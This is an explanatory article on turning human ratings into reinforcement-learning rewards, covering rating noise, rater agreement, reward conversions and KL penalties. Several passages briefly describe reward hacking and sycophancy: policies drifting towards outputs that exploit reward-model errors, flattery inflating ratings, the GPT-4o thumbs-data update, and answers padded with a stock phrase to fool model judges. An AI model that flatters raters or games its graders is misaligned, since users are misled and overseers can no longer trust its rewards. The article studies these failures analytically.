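# Human ratings as reinforcement learning rewards: noise, normalisation and divergence from the intended outcome

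## What does it mean to use a person's rating as a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get high rewards more often. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. No rule can score whether a text message cheered someone up or whether a chatbot's answer helped, so designers often ask people to rate the result. Someone taps a number from 1 to 5, or a thumbs-up, and software converts that rating into a reward.

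A rating is the answer a person gives on a fixed scale about an output, an experience or their own state; thumbs up or down is a scale with two points. The intended outcome is what the designer wants to improve, such as lower depression or a correct answer. The rating is a proxy, a measured quantity that the system optimises in place of that outcome. Designers generally know this. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to replies, and in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* they describe the heart as a practical stand-in for satisfaction.

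An app might send one of two supportive messages, A or B, and then ask for a rating from 1 to 5. Message A always receives a 3. Message B receives a 5 with probability 0.55 and a 1 with probability 0.45. The mean rating is 3.0 for A and 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2 for B. A learner that uses the raw rating as its reward will end up sending B once it has collected enough ratings.

Which message is better depends on the designer's goal as well as the ratings. If the designer wants the highest average mood, and each step on the scale represents an equal change in mood, B is better. If the designer mostly wants to spare people bad afternoons, A is better, because 45 percent of people who get B choose the lowest rating and nobody who gets A does.

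### From the intended outcome to the learned behaviour

A designer intends an outcome, and a person feels or judges a quality meant to reflect it. The person reports a rating, software computes a reward from that rating, and the app's learner uses the reward to shape its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and fixing a different step will not correct the failure.

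How good a response seems to the person rating it can differ from how well it achieves the intended outcome. A message may lift someone's mood for three hours without changing their depression, and a reader may sincerely judge a confident wrong answer to be good. This mismatch remains even if the ratings are honest and the learner is flawless.

The report can part from the feeling. One cause is the way the question comes. *Peering Through Preferences*, a study of how feedback reaches language models, compared scores that annotators gave to two responses side by side with scores for the same responses seen singly. As *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports, the two sets of scores were inconsistent about which response was better in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. (Ties on a coarse scale may account for some of that.)

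People also stop giving feedback. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let users of LambdaMOO, a text-based chat community, reward or punish a software agent for what it said. The agent learned the tastes of its two keenest trainers well, yet average reward fell over five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Both trainers gave less feedback as the agent's behaviour came to suit them. Boredom also contributed to the wider decline, since LambdaMOO users prized novelty, and we can't tell from the average alone whether users were bored or satisfied.

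Someone then has to decide what number to assign to a tap and what number to assign to silence. In Cobot, a hug counted for less than an explicit reward command. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, a framework for training agents by human approval, treated a signal of zero as no feedback and skipped it. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0, on a service where about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. Both choices have a rationale, but silence is missing data in the first system and a negative example in the second, so a learner would draw different lessons from the same user.

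Finally, the learner can fail to find the policy that its rewards favour. Knox and Stone's trainers taught a program to play Tetris, and by its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. It then stopped improving, while the best programs that trained on thousands of games without a human cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Knox and Stone blamed this limit mainly on how their program updated its estimates, and possibly on a formula too simple to capture what the trainers were rewarding, rather than on the trainers' judgement.

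### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, "Send B seven times in ten" is a policy for the app. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could write.

A reward is the score for one action, such as a rating of 5 given after Tuesday's message. An episode is a stretch of interaction that the learner treats as a unit, such as one game of Tetris or a sixty-day course of daily messages. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so sixty ratings of 3 make a return of 180. Many systems discount later rewards by reducing their weight at each step. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 each time, three ratings of 3 add up to 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13.

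An action can have a low immediate reward but a high return. A message that urges someone to phone an estranged friend might get a rating of 2 today, followed by a week of 4s. A learner that maximises only the immediate reward will learn not to send it.

A bandit is the simplest case, with one choice, one reward and no effect on later choices. If the app will message a person only once, choosing between A and B is a bandit problem. Much work on language models makes the same simplification by treating prompts as independent and giving each response a single reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026).

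A reward model is trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict a reward for new outputs. After training on ten thousand rated messages, it might predict a reward of 3.4 for a message C that nobody has rated.

Reward models make mistakes, and a policy under training can drift towards outputs that exploit them. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, which is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The learner then maximises

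mean reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where τ is a positive number that sets how much the movement costs. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each action, take the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then add these up.

Suppose the reference policy sends A and B equally often, for a mean rating of 3.1. Always sending B would raise the mean by 0.1, to 3.2. But that policy's divergence from the reference is ln 2, about 0.69, so with τ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.14, which exceeds the gain. The mean rating minus the penalty is highest when the policy sends B about 73 percent of the time, which gives a mean rating of about 3.15 and a penalty of about 0.02.

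### Rewarding a rating and rewarding a prediction

Systems that "train on ratings" can use them in different ways. In the direct method, which Cobot used, the reward for an action is the rating a person gave that action. People may rate too few actions for this to work well. Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged that the direct method would need too much human feedback to be practical for learners that require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

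The alternative is to fit a reward model to people's ratings and use its predictions when nobody is there to rate. Knox and Stone's Tetris player did this, and it could go on playing after its trainer had left. But the learner then maximises predicted ratings, which adds another step between the reward and the intended outcome. If the reward model overrates an unusual kind of output, training will push the policy towards that output, even though no person ever rated it highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new human judgements as the policy changed kept it from exploiting such weaknesses.

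The subject of the rating also matters. Someone who scores a chatbot's reply is rating an output, while someone who answers "How is your mood?" is reporting their own state. *A Text Messaging Intervention for Coping With Social Distancing During COVID-19* (Figueroa, Hernandez-Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to ask participants in the StayWell at Home trial for a mood rating from 1 to 9 three hours after each supportive text. A mood rating is more closely related to depression, the outcome the trial aimed to improve, than a rating of the text would be. However, it is harder to attribute to the text, because sleep, work and the news also affect mood. A rating of an output is easier to attribute to that output but less closely related to the intended outcome, and it is only as good as the rater's ability to judge the output.

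What a rating measures affects how far ahead the learner has to look. Knox and Stone have their agent maximise only immediate reward because they assume that a trainer who approves of a move has already weighed its long-term consequences. That is reasonable for someone training an agent to play Tetris. But someone reporting their current mood isn't predicting how they will feel next week, so treating that report as a bandit reward leaves later effects on mood out of the objective.

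### From reward buttons to comparisons and back

The learning version of Cobot went live in May 2000 and ran into most of the difficulties that later systems would have. Of the 254 people who gave it any feedback, 218 did so twenty times or fewer, while one user did so 594 times. Isbell and colleagues learned separate preferences for each user, partly so that the most active users would not determine how the agent behaved towards everyone else.

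TAMER followed in 2008. It modelled the trainer's approval instead of passing it directly to the learner. Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained the Tetris player. It reached its peak in three games, while the closest comparable program had needed 120. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argued for the approach in fields such as autonomous driving, where every trial is costly. They had already noticed in 2008 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move that earns approval in the first game may earn none later.

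In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours instead of scoring them. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the policy. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious reward formula. They chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some tasks, and comparisons were equally useful for learning.

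The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of winning a comparison to a difference in reward:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

If people who see both of the app's messages choose the one they would rate higher, B wins 55 percent of the time, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If B's good result were a 4 instead of a 5, its mean rating would drop to 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.65, well below A's 3.0. B would still win 55 percent of comparisons, so the fitted reward would still put it ahead. Simple comparisons show how often one option wins, but not by how much. They also determine only the gaps between rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out, so adding the same constant to every reward fits the data equally well.

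Language-model developers adopted this recipe, and it became standard. They fine-tune a model on good examples, fit a reward model to comparisons, then optimise the policy under a KL penalty. Some researchers still used ratings. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) fitted reward models to ratings of single clips, partly because a person comparing two bad clips can't say that both are bad.

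Ratings returned to large-scale use mostly because they cost less than comparisons. A comparison needs two outputs and someone willing to study both, often a paid annotator, whereas a product already in use can collect ratings through a button under a single reply. *KTO* (2024), which presents a training method that learns from single good-or-bad labels, argues that such labels are more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences, and that volume might make up for their weakness. Han and colleagues also favour user ratings because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what users want. Users rarely gave hearts, but Meta had enough traffic to build a training set of a million examples, in which the team raised the share of replies with a heart to 10 percent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o,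 then a model behind ChatGPT, similarly added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal.

The return to using signals from users as rewards has been partial. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen generations of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in *CharacterFlywheel*. They had millions of real conversations and trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user would keep talking. But they kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward because the signals from users stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

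## How noisy are ratings, and when does the noise average out?

Someone who rates a message 3 today might have rated it 4 an hour earlier. A learner can tolerate a lot of this noise because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out over many ratings. Averaging does not remove errors that are consistently in one direction. The amount of noise therefore matters less than whether it is related to the action the learner is choosing.

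### Where the errors come from

Random error is the variation that would remain if a person rated the same thing repeatedly under identical conditions. It includes slips of the thumb and hesitation between a 3 and a 4, and it doesn't consistently raise or lower ratings.

Differences in how people use the rating scale are harder to average out. If one person's 4 means the same as another person's 3, the difference persists from one rating to the next, so collecting more ratings from either of them won't remove it. Collecting ratings from many people will average it out, provided that generous raters are no more likely to see one option than another. Designers can also adjust for each person's rating habits, though this has drawbacks.

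Ratings also drift as people get tired or bored and their standards change, as happened with the trainers of Knox and Stone's Tetris player. Meanwhile, the learner's behaviour is changing. If an app mostly sends message A in January and mostly sends message B in March, and everyone's ratings sink by half a point in between, B will look half a point worse than it is. Sending both messages at random throughout would avoid this.

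The wording and context of a question can also change people's answers, especially when they have no firm opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings express real preferences, argues that people who judge chatbots on contested topics may also lack firm opinions.

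Some people don't give a rating. If they would have given the same ratings on average as the people who do, the designer loses data but the average isn't biased.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how closely different people agree when they rate the same things. Intra-rater reliability is how closely one person agrees with their own earlier ratings. Neither measures how well ratings reflect the intended outcome, because if every rater mistakes confident answers for correct ones, their ratings will still agree closely.

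A common measure of both is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

For ratings on a numerical scale, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whatever items they belong to. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. An alpha of 0 means two ratings of the same item differ as much as two ratings picked at random.

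Suppose one person rates four messages 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates the same messages 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two ratings of each message differ by 1, so D_o is 1. D_e is 3.43, and alpha is 0.71. The two people agree on the order of the messages and on every gap between them, so alpha is below 1 only because the second person rates every message one point higher. If we standardise each person's ratings, by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, alpha rises to 1.

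### An early test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well people agree about translations and then trained a translation system on their judgements. The experiment used recurrent neural networks, which newer designs have since replaced, and its rating data were tiny. But it followed the same ratings from agreement between people to the behaviour of the trained system.

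The researchers took 400 pairs of English translations of German sentences from TED talks. In each pair, one translation came from a general model and the other from a model adapted to TED talks. They picked pairs whose translations were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". The researchers showed a quarter of the items twice to check each student's consistency.

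| Judgements | Alpha between raters | Mean alpha within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point, raw | 0.2308 | 0.4014 |
| 5-point, standardised per person | 0.2820 | 0.4014 |
| Pairwise | 0.2385 | 0.5085 |
| 5-point, standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.5059 | 0.5527 |
| Pairwise, 5 most consistent raters | 0.3912 | 0.7264 |

Students agreed with each other about as much when giving raw ratings as when making comparisons. Standardising each student's ratings raised agreement (alpha) from 0.2308 to 0.2820, which suggests that some students favoured particular parts of the scale. There was no equivalent correction for comparisons. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant (p = 0.16).

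All of these values are low. Differences in taste can't fully explain this, because students rating single translations agreed with their own earlier answers at an average alpha of only 0.40.

For the learning experiments, Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each person's ratings, averaged the ratings of each translation, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and trained a reward model to predict them. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a second reward model to the comparisons. To keep the models from memorising such small datasets, they mixed in 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. They tested both models by correlating their predictions with the amount of editing each new translation needed to match a human one. The correlation should be strongly negative for a good reward model. It was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons.

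Even these weak reward models improved the translation system. It started at 27.0 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations that runs to 100. Training directly on the logged ratings raised the score to 27.5, the reward model fitted to comparisons raised it to 27.8, and the one fitted to ratings raised it to 28.1. Human reference translations, had they been available, could have added up to 7 points.

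A shortage of rated translations seems to have limited the system more than noise in the ratings did. When the researchers replaced the human ratings of the same translations with automatic scores calculated from reference translations, the system reached 28.2, only 0.1 higher. When they kept only the eight most consistent raters, alpha rose from 0.28 to 0.51, but the system stayed at 28.1. With unlimited automatic rewards for new translations, the system reached 32.5.

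Kreutzer and colleagues nevertheless centre their argument on reliability, partly because of an earlier failure. A translation system for an online shop had learned nothing useful from 148,000 user star ratings of about 70,000 product titles. The same methods had worked in simulations on the same kind of data, so the researchers blamed unreliable ratings. Purely random errors should have partly cancelled out over so many ratings, so the errors may not have been purely random.

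### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two recent datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts with ratings from the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

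The PRISM figure is fragile, since a much larger pool of pairs at the same similarity threshold gave 55 percent. Also, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses, so people may have had good reason to change their score in the other 71.

The clearest evidence of noise is a set of 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to the same response from the same model. The scores were 35 points apart on average. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to report, and that in 14 they had made one up on the spot. But the researchers only examined inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common such answers are overall.

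PluriHarms shows that averaging can cancel out inconsistencies in individual ratings, but does not always do so. It contains three pairs of prompts that one of the researchers judged to be equivalent requests in different words. Across these pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22 percent of people gave ratings that far apart, yet the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24 percent did so, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A reward model fitted to the second pair would score one phrasing as much safer than the other.

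Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters tended to be more lenient. They measured each person's inconsistency by comparing the spread of ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters rated content 13.19 points more harmful than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. In simulated panels of five raters, filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict for a reported 18.6 percent of prompts.

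Some of this link may come from the scale's upper limit. Someone who considers every prompt on a topic extremely harmful will rate them all near 100, which leaves little room for the ratings to vary. Real differences between prompts on the same topic would also count as inconsistency. The researchers left open whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

Raters can also end up using a five-point scale as if it had only two points. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns to ask the kind of questions a peer reviewer would ask about a scientific paper. In a pilot, the researchers rated questions from 1 to 5 on effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. After a quarter of the annotations, over 85 percent of ratings were 1 or 5, and the researchers switched to yes-or-no judgements. We can't tell whether the questions really were so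 polarised or the raters found the middle of the scale hard to use. Since the researchers did the rating themselves, other people might use the scale differently.

### Why zero-mean error only slows learning

We can write a rating as q + e, where q is the underlying score of an option and e is the error. If the error averages zero for every option, the average reward for each option is still q, so the noise doesn't change which policy is best. It doesn't change the average training update either, because standard methods change the policy in proportion to the reward. This holds even if the errors are large, or larger for some options than others, but they need to be mostly independent of each other. If a thousand raters are all in a bad mood, their errors won't cancel.

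Noise takes time to average out. Suppose two messages have underlying scores of 3.0 and 3.2, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. After n ratings of each message, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n). The app needs 200 ratings of each message before the true difference of 0.2 is twice the standard error. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2, it needs 800. Until then, it may favour a message because its errors happened to be positive.

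Rating errors can't average zero at the ends of a 1-to-5 scale, because someone whose honest answer is 5 can only err downwards, and someone whose honest answer is 1 can only err upwards. This bias isn't always harmful. If one in ten honest 5s is recorded as a 1 and one in ten honest 1s is recorded as a 5, the average for items that deserve a 5 falls to 4.6 and the average for items that deserve a 1 rises to 1.4. The gap shrinks from 4 to 3.2, but the better items still have the higher average.

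### When more ratings don't help

Errors that depend on the action are the most direct problem. Suppose a plain message has an underlying score of 3.2 and a flattering one has 3.0, but the flattery makes people rate it 0.4 higher than they otherwise would. Its average reward approaches 3.4, and further ratings only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. (If the designer's goal is to please people for a moment, the extra 0.4 isn't an error at all.)

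Missing answers cause the same trouble when the decision to answer depends on how the person feels. In the earlier example, message B gets a 5 with probability 0.55 and otherwise a 1, so its mean of 3.2 beats A's steady 3. Now suppose that 80 percent of people who would give a 5 respond, but only 40 percent of those who would give a 1. The average rating that the app receives for B is

(0.55 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.45 × 0.4 × 1) / (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4) = 3.84.

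If the response rates swap, so that unhappy people respond more often, the average is 2.52 and B looks worse than A. Assigning a rating to people who don't respond doesn't automatically solve this, because that rating also affects the ranking.

The third exception arises when software converts ratings into rewards. Suppose an answer of 4 or more earns 1 and anything lower earns 0. Two messages both have an underlying score of 3, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first message and 0.5 for the second. An answer earns the reward only if its error is at least +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time for the first message and about 2.3 percent for the second. The noisier message therefore earns about seven times as much reward on average, although the two are equally good.

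It can even succeed more often than a better message, since a message with an underlying score of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 succeeds only 12 percent of the time. (These figures allow fractional answers. If people round to the nearest whole number, the first two success rates become 31 and 16 percent.) The effect reverses above the cut-off, where a message with an underlying score of 4.5 succeeds 84 percent of the time with the smaller standard deviation and 69 percent with the larger one.

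A cut-off preserves the order of options if their errors have the same distribution. Averaging many ratings of an option before applying the cut-off is also much safer. The average of 25 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average for a message with an underlying score of 3 would almost never reach 4. But a learner that receives a reward after every rating applies the cut-off before averaging, so the averaging can't remove the distortion that noise has already caused.

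### Correcting for a known error rate

A designer who knows how often raters make mistakes can partly correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) gives a formula for rewards with two values. Suppose a good message should get 1 and a bad one 0, but raters mark 20 percent of good messages as bad and 10 percent of bad messages as good. The learner replaces every observed 1 with (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.1), or 1.286, and every observed 0 with −0.1 / 0.7, or −0.143. Good messages then get 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and bad ones get 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. For scales with more than two values, the method uses a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability that each true value turns into each reported value.

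The corrected rewards vary more than the true ones, and their variance grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, where ratings carry no information. The number of samples that guarantees good learning grows with 1 / (1 − sum of the error rates)². This factor is about 2 in this example, where the error rates are 20 and 10 percent, and would be 25 if both were 40 percent.

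Wang and colleagues tested the method on games with artificial noise. With estimated error rates, the method raised average scores on five Atari games by 85 percent when the error rate was 10 percent and by 81 percent when it was 30 percent. The gains varied by game, and in Seaquest the corrected reward did worse than the uncorrected one at the higher error rate.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the idea to software that marks language models' answers as right or wrong. They show that constant error rates make the expected reward an affine transformation of the true one. With the rates above,

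expected reward = 0.7 × true reward + 0.1.

Constant error rates on a two-point scale keep options in the same order, so they don't change which option has the highest expected reward. Correcting for the errors restores the size of the reward, which matters when training balances it against a KL penalty. But Cai and colleagues point out that standardising two-valued rewards within a group of responses cancels the correction completely, so they apply it after standardising.

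Researchers still use the approach. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) adds a similar correction when training agents to operate computers, but uses automatic evaluation instead of human ratings.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that error rates are constant. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges accept 35 to 67 percent of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose half of all plain answers and half of all answers padded with such a phrase are correct. At the error rates described above, plain answers earn 0.45 on average. With padding, the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 10 to 40 percent, so padded answers earn 0.60. If the designer corrects both using the average pass rate for wrong answers, 25 percent, plain answers earn 0.36 and padded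 answers 0.64. The correction nearly doubles the gap, which should be zero because both kinds of answer are correct equally often.

On longer scales, even an error that is the same for every option can change the ranking. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) notes that a general confusion matrix can alter which policy is optimal. Suppose people think one message always deserves a 3 and another deserves a 5 or a 1 equally often, so both have a mean of 3. If people politely report half of their 1s as 2s, the second message's mean rises to 3.25, even though they are equally polite about every message. The designer could correct for this, but would need to know the confusion matrix.

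The error rates are hard to estimate when the ratings come from people. Wang and colleagues collect repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and treat the most common value as the truth. This works only if the true reward never varies. The same message may cheer someone up on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, and the method would count one of those accurate ratings as an error. Cai and colleagues instead send a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Experts could check ratings of a chatbot's factual answers in the same way, at some expense, but nobody else can check a mood rating because only the person who gave it knows how they felt.

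## How is a rating turned into a bounded reward, and does the spacing between scale points matter?

Even accurate ratings must be converted into numbers for the learner. Designers usually want a bounded reward, which stays within a fixed interval such as 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. A fixed interval puts ratings from a 5-point scale and a 0-to-10 scale in the same range, and it keeps a single rating from changing the policy too much. But the conversion also sets how much larger the reward is for a 5 than for a 3, and that difference can change which action the learner selects.

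### The common conversions

The table below applies the usual conversions to a rating x from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the mean rewards of the two messages from the earlier example. Message A always gets a 3, and message B gets a 5 with probability 0.55 and otherwise a 1.

| Conversion | Formula | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0 to 1 | (x − 1) / 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
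| Linear, −1 to 1 | (x − 3) / 2 | −1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cut-off at 4 | 1 if x ≥ 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Cut-off at 3 | 1 if x ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Clipping | x − 3, limited to −1 to 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 3)) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Tanh | tanh(x − 3) | −0.96 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.10 |
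| Hand-chosen values | a list | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Linear conversions keep the steps between ratings equal. On any scale, subtracting the lowest possible rating and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible ratings gives a reward from 0 to 1. Doubling that reward and subtracting 1 gives a reward from −1 to 1. Which range a designer uses makes no difference for a single choice between messages, but the position of zero can matter in longer interactions.

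Binarising uses a cut-off to turn the rating into a yes or a no. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with that limit. In the table, clipping merges 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, so a message that raises someone's rating from 4 to 5 gets no extra reward.

The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped curves that are steepest in the middle and flatten towards the ends. Apart from steepness and range they are the same curve, since tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1. (Some designers use a sigmoid to hold back over-optimisation, which has little to do with the spacing of a rating scale.)

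B has the higher mean in six of the eight rows. A has the higher mean with the cut-off at 3 and with the hand-chosen values. If we rescale each row's rewards so that a 1 is worth 0 and a 5 is worth 1, B's mean is always 0.55 and A's mean is the value of a 3, so B has the higher mean only if a 3 is worth less than 0.55.

B still scores higher than A in the table under clipping, the sigmoid and tanh because all three are symmetrical around 3, so the reward for a 3 is exactly halfway between the rewards for a 1 and a 5. A scores higher if the designer centres the sigmoid on 2 instead, which gives A 0.73 and B 0.64. A also scores higher if the designer clips only the top of the scale by counting every 5 as a 4, which gives A a mean of 3 and B a mean of 2.65.

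The hand-chosen values give a change from 1 to 2 four times the weight of a change from 4 to 5. A designer who mostly wants to prevent bad afternoons might have good reason to choose them. Choosing the spacing means choosing what to optimise, even when a designer picks a cut-off for convenience.

### Which conversions keep the ranking

An affine transformation multiplies every rating by a positive number a and adds a constant b. Suppose an option gets ratings x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its mean reward is

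p₁(a x₁ + b) + p₂(a x₂ + b) + … = a × (mean rating) + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Since a is positive, the option with the highest mean rating also has the highest mean reward. Both linear conversions are affine, so B's lead is 0.05 with one and 0.10 with the other, but it never changes sign.

No other kind of conversion guarantees this on a scale with three or more points. If a conversion isn't affine, at least one rating between the ends is worth more or less than a straight line from the lowest to the highest would make it. Suppose a 1 is worth 0, a 5 is worth 1, and a 3 is worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. An option that gets a 5 with probability p and otherwise a 1 has a mean reward of p. For any p between 0.5 and 0.6, it has a higher mean rating than an option that always gets a 3, but a lower mean reward. Similar counterexamples exist for a 2 or a 4. A thumbs-up button has no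 middle rating, so any conversion that gives thumbs-up the higher reward is affine.

Uneven spacing is still harmless in some cases. If each option always gets the same rating, every conversion that gives higher ratings higher rewards keeps the options in order. It also keeps them in order if one option leads at every cut-off. To see why, we can write the mean reward as a sum over the steps of the scale:

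mean reward = value of a 1 + Σ (gap between k and k + 1) × (share of ratings above k),

where k runs from 1 to 4. The gaps are all positive, so an option with a larger share of ratings above every k has a larger mean reward, however large or small the gaps are.

A and B don't meet this condition. A has the larger share of ratings above 1 and above 2 (100 percent against B's 55 percent), while B has the larger share above 3 and above 4 (55 percent against A's zero). Their ranking therefore depends on how large the designer makes each step between scale points.

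### A cut-off in practice

In *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions*, Ameko, Boukhechba and colleagues (2020) used a cut-off to turn people's ratings into rewards. They wanted a program that would recommend ways of managing difficult emotions, such as seeking advice, eating food or tackling the problem head on. For five weeks, an app sent six surveys a day to 114 people with high social anxiety. Whenever people had tried to change how they felt, they named the strategies they had used and rated from 0 to 10 how well the attempt had worked. The researchers gave a reward of 1 to each rating above the average of everyone's ratings and 0 to the rest.

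The learner was a contextual bandit, which chooses an action based on a person's situation, such as where they are, who they are with and how much they have been moving. It learned from choices that people had already made and sent no recommendations during the study.

The cut-off changed the objective from how well a strategy works on average to how often it beats the average rating. If the average rating was 6.2, a strategy that people always rate 7 would get a mean reward of 1. A strategy that people rate 10 four times in five, and 5 otherwise, has a higher mean rating of 9 but would get a mean reward of only 0.8, so the learner would recommend the first strategy.

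Binarising the ratings might suit someone who values reliability, but Ameko and colleagues don't explain why they did it. A yes-or-no reward does suit logistic regression, which they used to predict it. Their cut-off also depends on who took part, so a rating of 6 could count as a success in one group and a failure in another.

People often used several strategies at once. In those cases, the researchers gave each strategy the rating for the whole attempt. This turned 4,627 surveys into 6,259 training examples for the ten strategies the program could recommend.

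Ameko and colleagues estimated a mean reward of 11.48 for the best learned policy, compared with 8.25 for people's own choices and 8.24 for random ones. These figures aren't success rates, because a reward that is always 0 or 1 can't have a mean above 1. They are presumably higher because of the weights the researchers used to correct for how often people chose each strategy. With the strictest limit on those weights, the estimates were 9.11 for the best policy and 7.84 for people's own choices, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers didn't train a version on the original 0-to-10 ratings, so we can't tell whether the cut-off changed the recommendations.

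### The argument that averages can't rank happiness

A linear conversion preserves the ranking by mean rating, but the mean counts a change from 1 to 2 as much as a change from 4 to 5, and people's feelings may not be evenly spaced along the scale. Economists have debated this problem for happiness surveys.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that surveys with a few possible answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. Happiness varies continuously, but a survey may offer only "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Each answer places a person within a range of happiness but doesn't show where that range begins and ends or where the person falls within it.

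Researchers often fill this gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But happiness has no natural unit, so we could stretch one part of the scale and compress another, and the result would fit the answers just as well, as long as happier people still ranked above less happy ones.

Suppose that happiness, h, follows a bell curve in two towns, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 in town A, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in town B. Town A is happier on average. If we measure happiness as e^h instead, every person stays in the same order but the top of the scale is stretched. The mean of e^h is e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h. This is e^0.7, or 2.01, for town A and e^1.125, or 3.08, for town B. The ranking reverses because town B has more people at the very top, where the new scale stretches most.

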